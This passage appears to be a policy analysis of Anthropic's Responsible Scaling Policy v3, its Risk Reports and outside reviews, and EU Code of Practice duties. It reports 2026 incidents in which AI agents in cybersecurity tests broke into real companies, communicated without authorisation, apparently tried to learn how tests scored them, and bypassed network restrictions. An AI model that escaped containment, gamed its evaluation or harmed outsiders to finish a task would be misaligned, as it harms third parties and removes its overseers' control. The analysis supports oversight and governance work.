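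But a company can also drop or postpone a goal for worse reasons. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it has failed to achieve it, and it publishes a log of changes with explanations. Still, Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress on them, and calls them "not hard commitments". Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. GovAI would have liked firmer promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap. Version 2.2 of the policy had something similar, a staffing estimate for ASL-3 security.

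The most serious loss is that the date by which security must be ready is no longer tied to the arrival of a dangerous model. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and its main security goal is due in July of that year. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals before such systems arrive, but if both dates hold, they will arrive before it meets the main one.

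Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to hold back such a model until the safeguards were ready, unless it invoked the exception for competitors. Under the current policy, missing the goal does not by itself require a delay, but Anthropic must disclose the miss in the next Risk Report, and its promise to delay when it has a clear lead still applies.

The new programme may also affect employees who report violations. Records of all critical development work would help investigators look into complaints. But they might also discourage employees from gathering evidence for a complaint, since a researcher who suddenly opens files outside her usual work could appear to be stealing them. Anthropic has promised to protect people who report breaches of its policy, so it would help if the company explained how its insider monitoring will treat them.

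### Algorithmic secrets

A developer's algorithmic secrets are the methods it uses to train models, such as unpublished training techniques and the settings that make a training run succeed. These methods are not specific to one model, so someone who steals them, rather than a single model's weights, can train new models if they have enough computing power. The developer has no safeguards on those models and may not know they exist.

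A duty triggered by a capability threshold fits these secrets poorly, because there is no obvious model to test. A technique invented during work on a harmless model might later help to produce a dangerous one. The frameworks therefore focus mostly on weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard covers weight theft, as do the theft clauses in its recommendations to the industry, even at the threshold for automated research. RAND also built its security levels around weights, and Google DeepMind kept that emphasis when it adopted them.

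Anthropic's plans go further than its formal standard. The role-based permissions it described in 2024 cover training techniques and settings as well as weights, and it planned to monitor access to valuable intellectual property. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that protecting weights was only one part of its security programme, which also covered other intellectual property and customer data. The roadmap also mentions protecting model training. OpenAI's framework covered algorithmic secrets from the start. The 2023 beta said that a "high" risk score might require the company to restrict access to them as well as to weights. One model's score could therefore trigger protection of know-how that was not specific to that model.

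There is a case for including the protection of a company's methods in its safety framework, even though companies already have strong commercial reasons to guard them. A company protects its trade secrets against rivals to the extent that doing so is profitable, and it would not suffer all the harm if a stolen method helped somebody else build a dangerous model. A commitment in the framework would at least give employees and outside reviewers something to check.

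Secrecy also limits what those reviewers can see. Anthropic may remove details of its training methods from the public version of a Risk Report to protect its intellectual property. In July 2026, it stopped giving the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, saying that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. Tighter control reduces the number of people a thief could target, but also the number who could notice that the company's account of a risk is wrong.

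## Risk reports, internal use and compliance reviews that cover the whole company

Those employees would be checking the Risk Report. Before 2026, Anthropic mostly assessed one model at a time. Staff wrote a Capability Report on what a new model could do and, if it needed stronger protection, a Safeguards Report on how the company would provide it. Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced the Risk Report as a recurring report on all the company's main models together. It also introduced a public list of goals and a plan for outsiders to review the reports.

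Anthropic first tried out such a report in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot on misalignment, the risk that a model works against its developer's intentions. They looked at the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer and judged the risk that these would contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Two colleagues and the evaluation group METR reviewed the report.

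### What a Risk Report covers

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen coverage date, plus any internal model that Anthropic has found could pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meets this threshold.

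In its risk reports, Anthropic covers each way it thinks its AI could cause a catastrophe, setting out what the models can do, how they behave, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It then rates the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also report any noteworthy lapse or change in its safeguards since the last report, any Roadmap goals it missed, and how it decided to start using new models internally during that time.

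Anthropic must also maintain any safeguard it describes in a Risk Report, or else track the change and report it, usually in the next Risk Report. Each report is therefore partly a promise about the company's conduct over the following months.

The rules on internal models matter because a developer may never release some of its most capable systems. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic described "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest released model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff use both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2. It also hasn't put Model 2 through its full set of pre-release tests. A framework that applied only when a company released a model would not cover Model 2.

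Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that it poses significantly greater risks than any model Anthropic has publicly analysed. Staff may have been using the model for some time before that determination.

### A threshold that measures the company

Since April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research has depended partly on how fast AI is progressing. A dramatic acceleration that probably comes from automation is enough to cross it.

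Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as double the baseline rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In its worked example, the baseline is a year in which computing grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain in effective compute. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The rate has therefore doubled if the company makes an 81-fold gain in a single year. (Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the work does not necessarily bring twice the progress.)

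The baseline also has to exclude AI's own contribution. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. An inspector would need years of the company's research records to check these comparisons and could not do so by testing a single model.

In July Anthropic said the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research far faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because this gives no strong reason to expect progress to accelerate. That makes sense if the fear is runaway progress. But the threshold also determines when an outside review becomes mandatory, so a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research before it had to undergo one.

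### Five versions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between February and July.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduces Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies that the research threshold concerns the pace of AI progress; states that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy does not list |
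| 3.2 | 29 April | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changes when a single model needs its own analysis |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold; adds the coverage date; narrows access to unredacted reports; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction; lets reviewers divide a report between them |

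The coverage date can now fall up to 30 days before publication, whereas version 3.0 required Anthropic to cover every model that was public on the day the report came out. For the August report, Anthropic chose 15 July, so the report did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which came out later that month. The change gives staff time to write a thorough report, but Anthropic may already have surpassed the models it covers.

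The rule on single models has also changed. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to publish an extra analysis if a newly released model was significantly more capable than the models in the latest Risk Report. It now compares the new model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. A series of modest improvements, each with its own system card, may therefore never require the extra analysis, even if together they amount to a large one, though the next Risk Report should still cover their combined effect.

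Anthropic now treats its company-wide risk assessment as the main document and amends it with documents about single models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes sections on how the model affected the analysis in the latest Risk Report. For Claude Mythos Preview, a more worrying model, it published a separate document between reports, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

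The Frontier Safety Roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy. Besides the security goals described above, Anthropic aimed in the first version to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It also planned to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of government policies that become stricter as the risk grows.

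Anthropic wanted to keep the best feature of its old policy, which had forced the company to build safeguards before it could launch a model. Goals that need several teams to cooperate tend to lose out to commercial work, and a public deadline gives managers a reason to put them first. All full-time employees receive the Roadmap, so they can see when Anthropic misses a goal.

By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals. It had launched its most ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Starting projects and writing a report are fairly easy goals to meet. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be a better test.

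### Outside reviews and their limits

An outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has made significant redactions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, so nobody at Anthropic can overrule the Trust on this. But only Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Trust's newer power to request a review does not depend on that decision.

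Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous abilities, and especially in how such tests can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a family or romantic relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic should not choose a team whose income comes entirely from companies like Anthropic. Reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

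No review was mandatory for the first Risk Report, but Anthropic piloted reviews. METR (2026) had already reviewed the February sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of the first Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research.

METR agreed with this conclusion but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's argument relied on a survey of staff about how they used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and limited choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its analysis overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully. METR was reassured by its own tests of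 Opus 4.6 and by the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Anthropic prepared changes to the section, but METR still concluded in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Outside review clearly worked in that METR publicly criticised Anthropic, but it had less effect on the decision. METR published its review in May, a month after Anthropic had released details of Mythos Preview, a much more capable model.

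Reviewers can also look at several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally, whether or not those agents were meant for sale. METR examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or control.

The RSP's other outside review is narrower. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm, for example, that Anthropic published its first two Risk Reports within six months of each other, but would not assess whether their conclusions were right. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings, and the policy's update log to May 2026 doesn't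 list any.

### What Anthropic has reported about itself

So far the public has learned about Anthropic's failures mostly from Anthropic itself. A modest example is its 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, which found four lapses in testing. Some tests had left out standard ways of drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so a model might have been more capable than its score suggested. Anthropic thought this risk was low and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically. It also defended finishing one round of tests three days late, saying the extra time had let staff improve them.

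The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a much more serious failure involving Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the filters, until April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but many of the vendors' checks were too weak to stop the people the filters were meant to guard against. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nobody was monitoring the conversations either.

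Anthropic then had one of its models search every message people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reasonably good evidence that nothing terrible happened, though it depends on how well the model spotted dangerous conversations. Anthropic said the discovery had raised its estimate of the chance that it had other, similar problems it did not know about.

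Anthropic has corrected its first report, which in February rated the risk from its models "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It now thinks the rating should have been "low". METR could not have been expected to notice the omission, since it reviewed only the section on automated research. Version 3.4 requires at least one outsider to see every section when Anthropic runs a full review, but a reviewer who sees only what Anthropic has written may still miss a risk that Anthropic has overlooked.

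For August, Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but wanted to allow for uncertainty. It had become less confident about automated research, because its clearest tests no longer register improvements in its models. It said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

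Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and began by noting the model's conflict of interest. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one part. It also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that revealed a lot about the models' alignment. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published them, but said it had not had time to address them fully. Publishing them shows some candour, but a model trained by Anthropic is no substitute for an independent reviewer. The Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report.

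Zvi, a regular critic, was sceptical of the reports at first, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The disclosures included training that had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Release tests would probably have missed many of these problems, because they arose from how the company trained and used its models.

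### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated without authorisation and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

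Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real companies. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. An earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) describes a further case. The UK's AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test.

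OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

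Anthropic set out its response on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had also improved its systems for containing and monitoring agents and developed new practices for outside testers. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which tended to rationalise their actions and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It planned an independent review by METR. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not given members of Congress the information they asked for, and pressed it to publish a full timeline and all of METR's findings.

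Both responses stopped whole classes of work, including work on models that had not been involved in any incident. A failure in the company's own operations triggered these company-wide measures.

### Which duties applied

Anthropic's existing duties covered the gap in its filters better than they covered the break-ins.

| Part of Anthropic's framework | Break-ins during tests | Filters off for contractors |
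|---|---|---|
| Maintain the ASL-3 protections | No, because they concern weapons and theft | Yes |
| Report on models' behaviour and on lapses in safeguards | Yes, though Anthropic discovered the break-ins after the August report's coverage date | Yes |
| Let staff report breaches of the policy | Only if the incident also broke a specific promise | Yes, if an employee had noticed |
| Delay development in certain cases | No, because this depends on the research threshold and on competitors | No, for the same reason |
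| Keep central records and have AI search them | Would probably have helped, but this is a goal for January 2027 | Uncertain, since Anthropic was not logging the conversations |

The duty to use the filters depended on the model. Once Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to a model, it could exempt trusted users from the filters only if it controlled and monitored their access. On the published facts, it failed to do this for the contractors. But the failure concerned the company as a whole, including its vendors, its settings and its lack of a complete list of where people used its models.

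No clause in Anthropic's RSP specifically covered the break-ins. The company has no capability threshold for hacking, which Zvi found odd, and the RSP does not specifically require it to keep agents contained during a test. The RSP recommends that the whole industry restrict and monitor models used inside companies, but in its own plans Anthropic promises only to describe its monitoring in its Risk Reports. Its security promises are mostly about preventing theft, whereas these incidents involved agents getting out of containment.

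OpenAI's framework covers cybersecurity, but its halt to development at the "critical" level depends on the model's capability. OpenAI's pauses in August and September responded at least partly to agents escaping their limits, and a model well below the critical level could do that if the company had set up the test badly.

An incident clause would fill part of this gap. For example, a company could promise to stop a type of test whenever an agent reaches an outside system, and to resume only after someone independent has checked the fix. Both companies did something like the first part without having promised to. A written rule would matter more when a company had more to lose by stopping.

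### The promise to pause

The pauses of 2026 came shortly after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. In version 2.2, it had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with Risk Reports, Roadmap goals and narrower promises that depend on competitors.

Critics say this replaces a rule with a description. Zvi objects that if-then commitments were meant to settle the response in advance, before a company is rushing to release something and has reasons to rationalise. He now expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. The change to the threshold for novel biological weapons gives this view some support. In February the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, but since May it has covered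 only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to the August report, Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic might well have had to declare the old threshold crossed. Under version 3.0, that would not have stopped a release, but it would have required Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and share policy proposals with governments. The rewording therefore mattered less than it would have under version 2.2, mainly because Anthropic had already given up the firm response.

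Anthropic's defence starts from its experience with the thresholds. It had hoped that reaching one would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Meanwhile, the American government became more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at the higher levels. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought that this would defeat the purpose.

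The rest of the argument is about collective action. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic would therefore promise only what it could do alone, recommend stricter measures for everyone, and match competitors who adopted them.

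This is a good argument against promising a long pause whatever anyone else does, but a weaker one for dropping firm conditions altogether. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, so the promise it gave up was less absolute than either side tends to suggest.

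OpenAI's August pause is some evidence against the fear that a company loses too much by stopping alone. OpenAI held back its main training work for weeks without a matching promise from Anthropic, which was using Model 2 heavily at the time. An analyst told Axios that if Anthropic did not pause while others slowed down, it would probably reach human-level AI first. But a company loses much less from a pause of a few weeks to repair its own controls than from an open-ended one, and OpenAI may have had little choice after its agents had attacked another company.

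Even if Anthropic had kept version 2.2 in full, it would have had no duty to stop testing when its agents broke into three companies, because the thresholds in its old promise concerned weapons and automated research.

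## Company-wide duties in the EU Code of Practice

Under the EU Code of Practice, a signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. When Anthropic, a signatory, found that its agents had broken into three companies, its own policy set no deadline for telling a government.

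### How a model brings in the company

The Code is based on the AI Act, an EU regulation. Article 55 of the Act gives four duties to every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Providers must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

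Whether a company has these duties depends on its models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk. Designation subjects the provider to Article 55 (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Article 55 is short, so independent experts wrote the Code to spell out how a provider could comply. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission calls the Code voluntary and confirms that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

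Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The chapter's duties therefore apply only to signatories that have a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which is how its glossary defines "model". A signatory without one need not, for example, appoint an executive to monitor risk or tell the AI Office about incidents. Having such a model triggers every duty in the chapter, so all the duties belong in the top row of the earlier two-by-two table, but much of what they require concerns the company.

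| Commitment | Content | Place in the two-by-two table |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | One safety policy for the company, with a yearly check | Top right, though the policy is largely about models |
| 2 to 5. Risk assessment and safety measures | Identify, analyse, judge and reduce each model's risks | Top left |
| 6. Security | Controls on networks, staff and buildings as well as on weights | Mostly top right |
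| 7. Model Reports | A report to the AI Office on each model | Top left |
| 8. Responsibility | Who manages risk, with what resources and in what culture | Top right |
| 9. Serious incidents | Standing records, and reports on what went wrong | Top right for the records, top left for the analysis of the model's behaviour |
| 10. Documentation | Files on models and on the company's key decisions | Both |

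The trigger makes little difference to the largest developers. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to withdraw every advanced model from Europe, so its company-wide duties are effectively permanent. The trigger matters more to a small signatory, which might take on the duties only when it trains a much larger model.

Recital (b), one of the introductory clauses that guide interpretation, does not rule out company-wide duties. In it, the signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant only for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". An AI system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot with a search tool, so the recital separates models from those products, not from the companies that make the models. It specifies who has the duties without limiting them to individual models. The distinction between models and systems is not strict either, because under the same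 recital signatories should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it.

### One framework and a yearly check

Under Commitment 1, a signatory adopts one Safety and Security Framework that takes account of all the models it is developing, selling or using. The signatory must explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers defined mainly by what models can do. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. The companies' own frameworks have very similar contents.

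The yearly check goes further than most of them. At least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, a signatory has to examine two things:

- **Adequacy.** Do the framework's processes suit the company's models, both now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next year?
- **Adherence.** Has the company followed its framework? It has to list any lapses with the reasons for them, and plan a remedy if they could recur.

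A signatory's yearly framework assessment is due sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, has been seriously undermined. A serious incident or near miss can provide those grounds if it suggests that the risks from one of the signatory's models are not acceptable. The incident may involve a similar model, so a break-in by one developer's agents could require another developer to reassess its own framework.

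Anthropic's annual outside review covers only whether it followed its procedures. Under the Code, a signatory's yearly assessment must also cover whether the procedures are good enough, but the signatory makes that judgment itself. It must give the AI Office its unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of approving it. The chapter has no equivalent rule for the yearly assessment, so the AI Office would probably have to ask for it.

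Signatories can rewrite their frameworks, but each update needs a changelog and the updated framework must be at least state of the art. Measure 4.2, a model-level rule, limits what they can remove, because it lets a signatory proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026 but remains a signatory. The Code's rule applies regardless of what competitors do, but each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, which makes the rule weaker than it looks.

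### Security

Under Commitment 6, a signatory first sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This definition is almost identical to RAND's level 3, which gives the budget in dollars. The Code does not list state hackers among the attackers every signatory must include, but a signatory must add any others it expects.

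The Code's definition of insiders is broader than Anthropic's and covers senior managers, senior researchers and AI models themselves. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard two months before the Code came out. Anthropic could meet the Code through separate European arrangements, but its public policy alone would be hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that a Security Goal cover people with high-level access.

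Appendix 4 has 25 security objectives, each with a suggested measure. Ten are about protecting unreleased model weights, for example by keeping a register of every place where the company stores them. The other 15 mostly concern the company as a whole: separate guest networks, filters for suspicious email, regular software updates, staff training on insider threats, and tools that detect intruders on all networks and devices. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It can also phase the measures in as its models become more capable, much as Anthropic once did with its safety levels.

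Two clauses make these duties depend on a company's models. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Protection for any model also ends when the company publishes its weights or securely deletes them. If all of a developer's models fell behind a downloadable one, the developer would have no security duty under the Code, even if its offices and staff had not changed.

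The appendix also calls for sandboxes, isolated environments in which a model can run code without reaching anything else. This provision is more relevant to the 2026 break-ins than anything in Anthropic's own policy. Its stated objective is to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, whereas the agents in those incidents attacked other companies. Sandboxes would help prevent both, so a regulator could reasonably ask about them under this clause.

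### Who is responsible for risk

Commitment 8 is the most purely company-wide part of the chapter, and an inspector could check all of it without testing a model.

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. A company can do this in its own way, but it gets the benefit of a presumption that it has complied if it assigns four jobs along these lines:

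- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or to another independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive who is not responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create the risk.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or other independent body whether the rest is working.

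Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler versions. A single director may do the overseeing, for instance.

This scheme closely follows the "three lines" model that banks and other large companies use. The managers who take risks are responsible for them, a separate risk function monitors those managers, and internal auditors check both. The scheme addresses a weakness in the companies' own arrangements, where the person who enforces the policy may also want to release the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, is also its chief science officer. If his job includes research, he could not be the independent monitor under this scheme, and Anthropic would need to give that role to another executive or meet the measure another way.

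The oversight role is easier to match with existing company bodies. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with no executives on it, and OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee. Internal audit is the newest element. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024 provided for various outside checks, but none set up an internal audit function.

Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management to see that the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power belongs on the list because a safety team cannot test a model properly without it and has to compete for it with the teams that train new models. The Code sets no minimum, so a signatory could argue at length about what counts as an "appropriate" amount.

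Under Measure 8.3 signatories promote a "healthy risk culture" and take steps to ensure that those responsible for risk are reasoned and balanced about it. Samwald and colleagues give seven examples of indicators, among them:

- leaders who explain the framework to staff;
- freedom to challenge decisions about risk;
- enough independence for the staff who assess models;
- anonymous surveys in which staff say they know how to raise a concern and feel comfortable doing so;
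- reporting channels that people use, and that lead to action.

The last two would help show whether a company's internal channels work. But they are examples of what a healthy culture might look like, joined by "and/or", and a signatory can point to others.

As the legal basis for these duties, the Code cites the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and recital 114, which gives accountability and governance processes as examples of how to do so. Article 55 itself does not mention committees, risk officers or culture. This is a reasonable basis for Measure 8.1, since a company cannot manage a risk if nobody is in charge of it, but a weaker one for staff surveys.

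### How non-retaliation became an example

The other two indicators in Measure 8.3 concern whistleblowers. One is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find. The other is that it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, made non-retaliation a separate commitment. It would have committed signatories not to retaliate against any worker who reported systemic risks from their models to the AI Office or a national authority, and to remind workers at least once a year of any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

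The final text describes a broader scope, covering "any person" with information from work done for the signatory and listing forms of retaliation that include legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. The clause protects a person "publishing or providing" information "to competent authorities", which leaves it unclear whether a researcher who went to a newspaper would be covered.

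The clause is weaker in the final text. Under the third draft, a signatory that punished a whistleblower would have broken a commitment outright. Under the final text, the AI Office would have to argue that the punishment showed a failure to promote a healthy risk culture, and the company could answer with evidence of good culture elsewhere. The yearly reminder now covers the company's own policy instead of the regulator's mailbox, so it is less useful to someone who no longer trusts the company.

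The chapter has no explanation for the change, but two reasons are plausible. First, Article 55 has no clause on whistleblowers, so critics could have objected that a separate commitment added to the law. Second, EU law already protects many whistleblowers. In recital (d), signatories recognise that Measure 8.3 leaves their obligations under the Whistleblower Directive intact.

Each member state has to write the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive into its own law. Employers with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel, and have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to an authority. If they are treated badly after reporting, the employer has to prove that the treatment had some other cause. The Directive also protects people who go public, but in narrower cases. Article 87 of the AI Act extends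 these rules to reports of infringements of the Act.

The Directive gives the people it covers much stronger protection than an indicator in a voluntary code, because they can enforce it in court. But it protects only reports of breaches of EU law. A researcher in Paris who reports that her employer hid a serious incident from the AI Office is probably covered. She is less clearly covered if she reports that the company followed its framework and reached a reckless conclusion. The third draft of the Code would have protected her in both cases, since it covered information about systemic risks whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Staff in California, where several of the largest developers are based, may not be able to rely on European employment protections at all.

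The mailbox now exists in some form. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Whistleblower Tool that lets people who work with AI providers securely report possible violations of the Act to the AI Office.

### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 has the firmest deadlines in the chapter. They are counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, in a serious incident.

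| Incident | First report due within | Same deadline in Article 73 of the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of a model's weights | 5 days | No equivalent |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

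Article 73 is the Act's incident-reporting rule for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Code appears to take three deadlines from Article 73 and add one for the incidents that frontier models seemed most likely to cause.

A signatory's first report on an incident gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, and what the signatory has done or recommends that the authorities do. The signatory then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution, which analyses the root cause, including the inputs that produced the model's behaviour and any safeguards that failed. The signatory keeps its records for at least five years.

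Much of this is about one model's behaviour, but the company has to be able to reconstruct it. The reason is in Recital (j), where Signatories recognise that they cannot track and report this information "at the model level only in retrospect", because by the time they learn of an incident the evidence may be scattered, overwritten or lost. The phrase is mostly about timing and does not rule out model-level tracking. A company that wants records from before an incident has to keep them for all its models, since it does not know which one will cause an incident.

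The five-day deadline starts when a company becomes aware of a break-in, so Anthropic would not have missed it during the three months before it noticed the earliest of its own break-ins in 2026. A company with poor records can therefore comply with the deadline for longer than a company with good ones. The duty to keep track of incidents prevents this, and it applies to the company's logging and monitoring as a whole.

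According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall view. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

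### Where the clauses came from

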